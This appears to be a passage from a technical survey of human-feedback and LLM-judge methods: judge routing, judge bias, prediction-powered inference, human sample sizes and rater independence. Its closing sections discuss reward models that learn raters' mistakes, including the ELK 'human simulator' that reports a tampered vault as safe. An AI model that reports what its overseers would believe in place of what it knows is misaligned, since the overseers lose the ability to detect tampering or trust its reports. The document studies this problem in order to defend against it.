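The comparison covers only the first of eight rounds. The researchers considered it infeasible to repeat the whole process with parts removed, because each round builds on the one before and annotation takes a long time. Cost and access limits also kept them from using the strongest reasoning models as judges, and newer judges may do better than 0.1 points without human help. The annotators followed written guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, which makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority tastes. In the second stage, if a source label is wrong and the reward model makes the same mistake, the pair stays in without anyone checking it.

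### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Skywork's pipeline used LLM judges before training the final reward model. Developers can also use an LLM judge while a policy trains, but a judge that reasons at length before answering is many times slower than a reward model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the judge only for pairs that were unfamiliar to the reward model.

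The reward model reads both answers together and produces two numbers. One, g, is a raw estimate of how much better the first answer is. The other, u, starts at 1 and grows with the pair's distance from the training data. The prediction is g/u, so an unfamiliar pair gets a more cautious prediction. If u is above a threshold, the software sends the pair to the judge, which names a winner or declares a tie.

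The rule excludes pairs where g is near zero but u is low. These pairs are difficult because of rater noise rather than model uncertainty, and a stronger judge can't resolve differences in taste.

The policy trains on differences between answers. For each prompt it writes several, and each answer's training signal is its average advantage over the others:

advantage of answer i = average over the other answers k of ( rᵢ − rₖ )

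Each difference can come from either the reward model or the judge, so the two sources fit into one calculation.

With the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the uncertain pairs produced more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random ones. The equal number of calls makes this a fair test of the routing rule. The only human input was the preference dataset used to train the reward model, and no person judged the policy's new outputs. The method therefore relies on the judge being right about pairs unfamiliar to the reward model, and it does not correct the reward model's errors on familiar kinds of pairs.

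The benefit of routing depends on the gap in accuracy between the two models. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, Xu and colleagues cite 46.6% accuracy for an earlier Skywork reward model, which is worse than guessing, and 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 86.5% on the same part. With that reward model, sending these pairs to DeepSeek-R1 would mostly add delay.

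### Why a judge's average is not enough

Many evaluations now use an LLM judge's ratings of a system to estimate how people would rate it, usually because the judge agreed with people on an earlier sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can fail badly when the systems being tested are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets them right and 15 more. If we mark both models against the judge's answers, each loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. A loses 10 points and scores 90, while B loses 15 and scores 85, so the better model ranks second. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, whose own accuracy was 79%, to grade the ten best models on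 MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

High agreement doesn't prevent this. If a judge agrees with the correct scores on a fraction r of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The estimates for two models could be off in opposite directions, so the judge is sure to rank them correctly only if their estimated scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points.

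Collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't help either. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined a popular correction that adds a term for length or formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ( quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B) )

where c is the judge's taste for length. If we raise every answer's quality by δ times its length and lower c by δ, every prediction stays the same. The verdicts therefore fit equally well whether the judge is biased toward long answers or the long answers are better. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 left the question exactly as open as before. A statistical program will still print a value for c, but the value comes from the program's starting assumptions.

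Two remedies worked in the experiments. The first was showing the judge the same content at two lengths, which separates length from quality. The second was applying the correction only if it improved agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more of these labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 simulated decisions. The correction helped with five cheaper judges but had no effect on the strongest ones.

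### Correcting the judge with a random human sample

A more general remedy is to measure the judge's error on a random sample and subtract it, whatever its cause. This is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Let h be the human score for an answer, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and let j be the judge's score. People rate n answers chosen at random. The judge rates those and N others. Then

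estimate = average of j over the N other answers + average of ( h − j ) over the n rated answers

Suppose the judge approves 78% of 50,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 of them, people approve 70% and the judge approves 76%. The judge's rate is six points too high on the sample, so subtracting six from 78 gives an estimate of 72% for human approval of all the answers. This is higher than the 70% in the sample because the judge approved a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly worse than average.

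The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's approval rate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What a good judge improves is precision. When N is large, the first average has almost no sampling error, and what remains is the variance of h − j divided by n. A poor judge could make that larger than the variance of h alone, so the method multiplies j by a weight w in both places:

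Var( h − w j ) = Var(h) − 2w Cov(h, j) + w² Var(j)

This is smallest when w = Cov(h, j) / Var(j), and its value there is Var(h)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. An ordinary average of n human scores has variance Var(h)/n, so the judge makes n labels as good as

n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between judge and people | Gain in effective sample size | What 200 human labels are worth |
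|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 267 |
| 0.71 | 2 times | 400 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 556 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 10 times | 2,051 |

These figures already assume an unlimited supply of judge scores. A tenfold gain needs a correlation of about 0.95, and few judges of open-ended answers come close.

The correlation between a judge's verdicts and people's can be low even when agreement is high. If people approve 90% of a system's answers, and a judge approves 90% at random without reading them, the two have the same approval rate and agree 82% of the time. But the correlation is zero, so adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human labels doesn't make the estimated approval rate any more precise.

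Rater noise also limits the correlation. Suppose a system wins about half of its comparisons, and the judge's score for each answer is exactly the share of raters who prefer it. No judge could predict individual raters better without knowing who they are. In this case ρ² is 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters agree. At 73% agreement, as among InstructGPT's labelers, ρ² is 0.46, and the 200 labels combined with the judge's scores are as precise as 370 labels alone. A tenfold gain would require two raters to agree on 95% of pairs.

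Even when a model has nothing left to learn about its raters, it can save less than half of the labels needed to estimate their average opinion. If we knew the model was perfect, we would need no labels, but we need them to find out whether it is.

### When the judge is no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for systems at the frontier, where the best available judge may be no more capable than the model it is judging. It applies under these conditions:

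- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the expensive labels are the truth.
- The answers that receive those labels are a random sample.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the effective sample size and halve the number of ground-truth labels needed.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 errors. The gain is largest if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and raises 100 false alarms. Only half of the answers it flags are then wrong, which gives ρ² = 0.44 and a gain of 1.8. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, the gain is only 1.25. A better model makes the problem worse because there are fewer mistakes to find, while the judge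 errs just as often.

A better correction method won't remove this limit. For right-or-wrong scores, the team proves that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can achieve lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the same samples. In their experiments, the gain was below the limit more often than near it. On MMLU, it stayed under two except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it sometimes approached two but never reached it.

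Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat. On MMLU it raised the gain for every model tested, though the gain for the strongest models still did not exceed two. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) found the same pattern when three language models labeled social-science texts. When the estimates were corrected with human labels, using probabilities instead of verdicts reduced their error by 3% to 21% in all nine comparisons. Without human labels, probabilities did better than verdicts in only five of the nine, so a program should store the probabilities but not replace the human sample with them.

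The limit of two doesn't hold in several common situations:

- **Judging is easier than answering.** A judge with a reference solution, or one that can run the code, may be far more accurate than the model. If it makes a fraction f of the model's mistakes, the maximum gain is 2/f. A tenfold gain is possible only if the judge makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.
- **The model is weak.** Companies often deploy small models to save money, and a frontier judge can evaluate these efficiently.
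- **The scores are win rates between similar systems.** A judge that agrees with people 66% of the time is above a win rate of 52%, so the theorem doesn't apply. Disagreement between raters then sets the limit described earlier, which is often just as tight.
- **The sample is not uniform.** Labeling more answers where the judge is unreliable can improve the estimate. When the team tried a version that sampled separately by group, the judge still rarely gave more than a twofold gain at the frontier.

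### How many human labels to collect

The gain formula assumes unlimited judge scores, but a program has to choose actual numbers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n\*, the number of human reviews that the study would need with no judge at all. If the judge scores N answers, including those that people review, the number of human reviews needed is

n = N / ( 1 + ( N/n\* − 1 ) / ( 1 − ρ² ) )

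As N grows, n falls toward n\*(1 − ρ²) and never goes below it. These are the results when n\* is 200:

| ρ² | Judge scores 400 answers | Judge scores 2,000 | Minimum, however many it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Most of the reduction in human reviews comes from the first judge scores. At ρ² = 0.70, 2,000 scores reduce the number of reviews needed from 200 to 65, and a million more scores could reduce it by only another five.

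Kim criticizes the common practice of collecting human ratings to validate a model judge and then throwing them away. Agreement on a convenience sample doesn't show that the judge and the experts are rating the same quality, and agreement can vary widely within one project. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

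When the judge's reliability varies, people should review more answers where it is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has ρ² of 0.8 on one group of 500 answers and 0.3 on another. The best split requires people to review 94 answers, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reviewing the same share of each group would take only slightly more, about 101, but a badly chosen split can need 195. If nobody knows how reliability varies, sampling evenly therefore adds little work.

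A larger risk is getting ρ wrong. The estimate has to come from a pilot study, and if a pilot of 100 answers gives a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.86. In the example, the minimum would then be roughly 100 reviews at the lower correlation and 50 at the higher one. It is safer to plan with the lower correlation.

Some evaluations need a decision instead of an estimate, such as whether a model's failure rate is below 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to measure how often the judge flags real failures (its true positive rate, T) and how often it flags good answers (its false positive rate, F). A model that fails exactly 10% of the time should have this share of its answers flagged:

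F + ( T − F ) × 0.10

The method certifies the model only if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than that. The margin must cover the uncertainty in T and F, and can be large. Suppose people label 200 answers and the judge scores 10,000. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the model passes only if its true failure rate is around 5% or less. Using the 200 human labels alone, it could pass at about 6.5%, so this judge makes the test worse. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.02, the model could pass at nearly 8%, and the judge becomes worth using. Prediction-powered inference usually has more power to certify a good model than this method. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their method shows which of the judge's two error rates is the problem.

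### Audits that may stop early

People running an audit like to watch the results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. This is a mistake with ordinary confidence intervals. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if it is checked once, at a preplanned point, but someone who checks it after every label has many chances to stop when it is wrong.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe an audit that allows for this. Its intervals are wider, so that the chance of ever being wrong, at any point in the audit, stays below the chosen level. The audit works as follows:

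1. Answers arrive one at a time, and one or more LLM judges score each of them.
2. The program predicts how variable the human label would be, using the labels collected so far. The more variable it is, the more likely the program is to ask a person.
3. Every answer keeps some minimum chance of going to a person, even when the judges are confident.
4. Each human label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If an answer had a 1-in-20 chance, its label stands for 20 answers.
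5. The interval updates, and the audit can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

Step 3 matters most for keeping the estimate accurate. If the program collected no human ratings of answers on which the judges were confident, no weighting could correct for the judges' errors on those answers.

On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative with the same guarantee. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance can get a 95% interval that wide from about 385 random labels, without a judge. Being free to stop at any time therefore takes more than twice as many labels, so it makes sense mainly when nobody knows beforehand how much precision the decision will need, or when monitoring has no planned end.

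### When to substitute, and what to keep

For training, predicted labels can replace most human ones when the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, on the current policy's outputs and in each category that matters. For estimation, predicted labels should never stand alone. They can reduce the human sample, and the correlation determines by how much. In practice:

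1. Draw 400 of the current policy's outputs or pairs at random, and have two people judge each without seeing the predicted label. Compare human–human agreement with human–judge agreement. Each rate has a standard error of about two points, so this will catch a judge that is six points worse but not one that is two points worse.
2. If the judge passes, train one model on predicted labels and another on the human labels that the same money would buy. Let people compare the results. Agreement on individual labels doesn't show what a policy will learn from them.
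3. Keep a random human sample in every later round, and keep it out of training. Replace it whenever the policy changes.
4. To estimate a rating, calculate ρ from the same 400 items. If ρ² is below about 0.2, the judge saves less than a fifth of the labels and may not be worth the trouble.
5. Otherwise, use Kim's formula with a cautious value of ρ. An estimate within five points needs about 385 human labels alone. With ρ² = 0.5 and 4,000 judge scores, it needs about 200.
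6. Measure the correction separately for each system in a comparison. A judge that favors one of them by five points will decide a close contest, and a correction averaged over both will hide it.

Several LLM judges can replace a single one, but if they make the same mistakes, their agreement doesn't justify a smaller human sample. If people see the predicted label before giving their own, or write their judgments with help from the same model, the measured correlation between predicted and human judgments will be too high, and a sample size based on it will be too small.

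## Keeping judgments independent of the model and of each other

A sample of human labels can expose a model judge's errors only if the raters judged for themselves. A rater may paste the question into a chatbot or see the predicted label before choosing. Someone who reads one model's answers all day may come to expect its structure and tone, and mark down answers that lack them. In each case the rater's labels move toward the model's, so agreement rises but the labels provide less new information.

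Suppose half the answers in a set are correct, and a rater and an LLM judge can each tell whether an answer is correct with 80% accuracy, making unrelated mistakes. The rater copies the judge's verdict on some answers, and nobody knows which ones.

| Share of verdicts the rater copies | Rater's accuracy | Agreement with the judge | Chance that a shared verdict is right | What the rater's label adds to the judge's |
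|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 94% | 0.18 bits |
| Half | 80% | 84% | 86% | 0.06 bits |
| All | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0 |

The rater's accuracy never changes, so a test on questions with known answers would not reveal the copying. A program that uses agreement as a quality check would rank the rater in the last row highest.

### How often raters consult a language model

The early figures on crowdworkers' use of language models come from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

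Their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, asked researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others missed such responses. These are shares of researchers, so they don't show whether use by workers has risen since 2023. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

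There is no comparable figure here for raters who only choose between two answers. They have less to gain from a chatbot when a comparison takes a few seconds, but more when it requires checking facts. Their chatbot use is also harder to detect. The researchers who noticed model-written text relied mostly on its style and on unusually fast completion, and a choice between two answers contains no text to examine. Copying from a chatbot is a greater risk with written critiques, which matters because they were the most useful kind of feedback in Ye and Benton's experiments.

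### What suggestions do to labels

Some programs show raters a predicted label to review, which is meant to speed up their work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked which themes applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI source, or as options already highlighted.

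GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. On the New York excerpts, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 with them, though an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped may account for part of the difference. Workers with suggestions generally reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They also adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The same language models scored significantly better against these labels than against the unaided workers' labels.

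Common quality controls would have missed the problem. Workers failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between the groups. The checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, but a suggestion has the most influence when several answers are plausible. A majority vote doesn't help either if all five people saw the same suggestion.

The same effect would weaken the statistical correction described in the previous section. In that section's example, the judge's approval rate was six points too high. If raters had copied half of its verdicts, the measured gap would have shrunk to three points, and half of the judge's bias would have stayed in the estimate.

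### What fact-checkers did with confident predictions

People don't always follow a model closely, even when they should. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave 1,501 people 30 statements each to classify as true or false. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a $20 prize.

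When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people classified 62% of statements correctly, so they had information that the estimate did not reflect. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also made less effort when GPT-4o was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with 50%. The researchers attribute people's failure to follow good predictions almost entirely to overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

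A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, compared five ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with the estimate reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

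GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%. Automating the confident cases helped because people overrode too many correct predictions. Automation would have no advantage over someone who combined the estimate perfectly with their own knowledge, because that person would never do worse than the estimate alone. Sending the uncertain cases to people helped because their own information made a difference there.

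The last two rows matter most for a feedback program. When GPT-4o handled the cases it was confident about, hiding its estimate from people lowered performance by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People could therefore label the uncertain cases independently with almost no loss in performance.

Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o because they knew which statements were true. A reward model's confidence can't be checked this way, so a program that automates the cases where the model is confident still needs the random human sample described earlier. Human judgment also adds less on this task now that models have improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would still send people a substantial share of statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. That estimate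 combines the new model's predictions with data on how people behaved in 2024.

The fact-checkers gave predictions too little weight, while the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study readily adopted suggestions. The tasks differed, since the fact-checkers had correct answers to find and were paid for finding them. Even so, a rater who would be more accurate by giving a prediction more weight can already be relying on it too much for the label to count as separate evidence.

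### Counting the same evidence twice

Assistance can also make a rater less accurate, even when the prediction contains real information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model how this happens in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates as if they had no clues in common, and so counts the shared clues twice. This error is called correlation neglect.

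Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. The person's expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) alone. With the AI's estimate it is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error if the clues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and the AI system is half as precise as the person (τ_A = 0.5), the person's error alone is 0.50. Adding the AI's estimate lowers this to 0.40 if the two share no clues and 0.48 if they share half, but raises it to 0.54 if they share 90%. Someone who allowed for the 90% overlap would get 0.498, only 0.002 below the person's error alone.

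In this model, assistance always helps when the overlap is below half. Above half, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

With an overlap of 60% and the same starting values, an AI system with precision below 0.4 makes the person's judgments worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person and the AI system do better together than either does alone. Above about 1.2, the AI system does better without the person.

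A reward model's judgments probably overlap heavily with its raters' because it learned from their labels. When raters see its prediction, they may mistake their own earlier opinions for a second source that confirms their new one. This applies the theory, which Amin and colleagues did not test on data. The fact-checking experiment is a poor test of it because people's unaided assessments correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

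### How many separate opinions a panel contains

Correlated errors also limit what a program gains from asking more judges. If n judges' errors have equal variance and any two have correlation r, the average of their errors varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges' errors. With r = 0.5, 32 judges count as 1.9, and no number of judges could count as more than two. Three equally accurate judges with r = 0.1 count as 2.5.

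The formula also applies to people. Suppose ten raters, whose errors are otherwise independent, each copy the same chatbot on a random third of the items. If the chatbot is as accurate as they are, the correlation between any two raters' errors is one-ninth, the chance that both copied, and the ten raters are only as informative as five independent ones. Unaided raters can also share errors, which the next section discusses.

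Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this for a panel of recent models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The judges labeled 1,000 items in each of three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. The researchers then ran a similar check on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, with a somewhat different panel of 32. They calculated three quantities:

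| What 32 judges are worth | Three language tasks | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes, by the formula above | 2.0–2.2 | 1.7 |
| Random human labels that match people's overall split equally well | 2.3–3.8 | 1.5 |
| Random human labels whose deviations from that split are equally varied | 4.2–6.5 | 2.8 |

The formula uses only whether each judge picked the most common human label. If people split 60–30–10 among three labels, a vote for the second and a vote for the third count as the same error. The middle row compares the panel's full split of votes with the split among people. The last row measures how many different ways the judges depart from people, but not how far their average is from the human split, which can be large even when the judges depart in varied ways.

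The middle row applies when the goal is to estimate what share of people would approve an answer. On that measure, five people drawn at random from the same population would do better than all 32 models. Adding models would barely help. If further judges resembled the first 32, an unlimited number of them would match 2.4 to 4.0 human labels on the language tasks.

Choosing different judges helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their worth on the middle measure rose by 11% to 33%. The models removed were strong but redundant. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

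### Safeguards and what they cost

The most useful safeguard is to have the rater commit to a label before seeing any prediction, and to store that label permanently. If the rater then sees the prediction and changes their mind, the program stores the second label separately. The second look takes extra time, and raters may be reluctant to revise an answer they have already given. Working without a prediction added little time in the fact-checking experiment, where people who decided every case took about 49 seconds per statement without the estimate and 45 with it.

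A held-out panel protects against slower changes. Its members never see predicted labels, and their labels never enter training. If they and the regular raters judge the same 400 items, the program can compare how often each group agrees with the reward model. A gap of about six percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. If the regular raters agree more, they may have absorbed the model's preferences. But their labels also trained the model, which would raise agreement even if they had never seen its predictions. A second panel of new raters working under the regular conditions would help distinguish the two explanations.

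Rotation limits how long anyone reads one model's answers, but each new group needs training and screening. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several, researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, mostly for inattention. Discarding their work raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. Rotating the same people between models or tasks avoids most of this expense.

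Asking raters for reasons lets an auditor see what a label depended on. But free text is what people most often have a chatbot write, and Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that stated reasons can be unreliable. Before seeing a prediction, raters could instead highlight the passage that decided their judgment or link to the source they checked. Doing this on one item in ten would limit the extra work.

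Checks on tool use are the weakest of these measures. Among the researchers in the survey who had noticed model-written responses and taken precautions, about two-thirds had warned workers against using language models, 61% had used attention checks, and a third had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning can give workers the idea of using a model, that a determined worker can get around technical barriers, and that no detector is reliable enough to justify withholding pay. For choice labels, a program could include a few items on which popular chatbots make a mistake that careful readers rarely make. A rater who repeats most of those mistakes has probably consulted a chatbot. The program would need to replace these items as chatbots improve.

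Where the program knows the ground truth for some items, it can measure directly whether human labels still add anything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, set out the method:

1. Train a simple model to predict the ground truth from the predicted labels alone.
2. Train another on the predicted labels and the human labels together.
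3. Compare their scores on items that neither has seen. The difference is what the human labels add.

The score should reward accurate probabilities, not just correct verdicts. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, the rater adds 0.18 bits, but a program that must name one verdict is still right only 80% of the time. This is because it has to guess whenever the rater and the judge disagree. If the difference in score shrinks from one round to the next while agreement rises, the raters have probably begun to follow the model, or the model has learned what they know.

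### When assisted raters are more accurate

Independent judgments can still be inaccurate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowdworkers repeat text-coding tasks from published research. The crowdworkers agreed with the original human coders less than language models did, and the models' agreement with the coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with one another. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to decide every case were 3.5 points more accurate when they saw GPT-4o's estimate. A program that forbids raters from using a model's help may therefore get worse labels.

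People often combine evidence badly. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human–AI teams did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Agarwal and colleagues built a classifier that combined GPT-4o's estimates with the assessments of people who had seen those estimates. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time, and the people were right 73.3% of the time. Where a program can calibrate on known answers, it should consider collecting separate judgments and letting software combine them.

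Accuracy should come before independence when the question has a correct answer, the program needs a single label for training, and nobody will use that label to evaluate a model. A rater correcting a drug dose in a training example should use every reliable source. The best sources are those whose errors the model doesn't share, such as a reference work or, for code, a test that runs it.

Independence should take priority for any label used to test a reward model, correct a judge or decide whether to stop training. It should also take priority on matters of taste, because a chatbot doesn't know a rater's preference better than the rater does. A program that needs labels for both training and testing can train on assisted labels and test on blind labels from separate items.

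## Checking whether the model has learned the raters' mistakes

Raters who work alone and never consult a chatbot can still make the same mistake. If everyone on a project trusts an answer more when it cites a study, and nobody checks whether the study exists, they will approve the same wrong answers. Casper and colleagues report that, in practice, asking annotators to select text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. A reward model can learn such a mistake as easily as anything else, and more labels from the same people will then make the model more certain of it.

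### Why the labels favor the mistake

Suppose raters label 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, and 50 of the labels are wrong because the raters trusted a citation to a study that doesn't exist. A reward model that recognizes correct answers matches 950 of the labels, while one that has learned what the raters believe matches all 1,000.

Suppose both models assign 95% probability to their own verdicts. They have the same loss on the 950 correct labels. On each of the other 50, the loss of the model of the truth is higher by log₂(0.95/0.05), or 4.25 bits, for a total of 212 bits. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the model of the raters. With 10,000 labels and the same share of mistakes, the difference would be ten times as large.

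Random slips don't have this effect, because no model can predict which answers they will affect. Collecting more labels averages them out but gives the model more evidence for a systematic mistake.

Testing on held-out labels doesn't reveal whether a model has learned the raters' mistakes, because the same raters made those labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that predicts the raters perfectly would score 100%, while a model that always gives the correct answer would score 95%.

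If the raters made no mistakes in the training data, the two models would match every label and have the same loss, so the labels couldn't determine which model training produces. The models would give different results later, when the policy writes an answer that would fool the raters.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem and worked through it in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks good. But the system can predict such a video only if its internal model includes the tampering.

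The researchers want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from that internal model. The training data are people's answers about situations simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters fit these data:

- The direct translator takes what the system has inferred about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

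The direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people can tell what happened. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The two fit the training data equally well if the people who wrote the answers made no mistakes, but the human simulator fits better if they made even one. A reward model is in the same position as the reporter, since each of its labels records what a person concluded from the screen.

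One proposal in the report is to take labels from the person who made the plan. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and a trusted operator exploits number 9. Someone watching the video might consider three others, find no sign of them and conclude that all is well. The operator knows about the exploit, so the operator's label counts against a reporter that simulates the observer.

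Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, would also match the operator's labels but would still fail on tampering that no person could understand. They reject any method for which they can construct a plausible case of failure, a much higher standard than most feedback programs need. The operator's labels would still correct many ordinary mistakes, and the same idea is useful for testing raters, as described below.

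The argument shows that labels alone can't rule out a human simulator, but not how often training produces one. Researchers have studied that question by experiment.

### How much strong models copy weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human raters. The experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on correct labels. This is the supervisor, and it makes many mistakes.
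2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered:

( student − supervisor ) / ( ceiling − supervisor )

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

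Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the task closest to a feedback program, predicting the preferences OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% of it and almost never more than 20%.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but these students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the ChatGPT preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, or 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

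Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But a large model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because it has read an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

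### Which mistakes the student inherits

Another of their experiments compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features to answer science questions. In one version, the labels came from a supervisor that used only some of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake, and it did little better than the supervisor. In another version, the same share of labels was wrong at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

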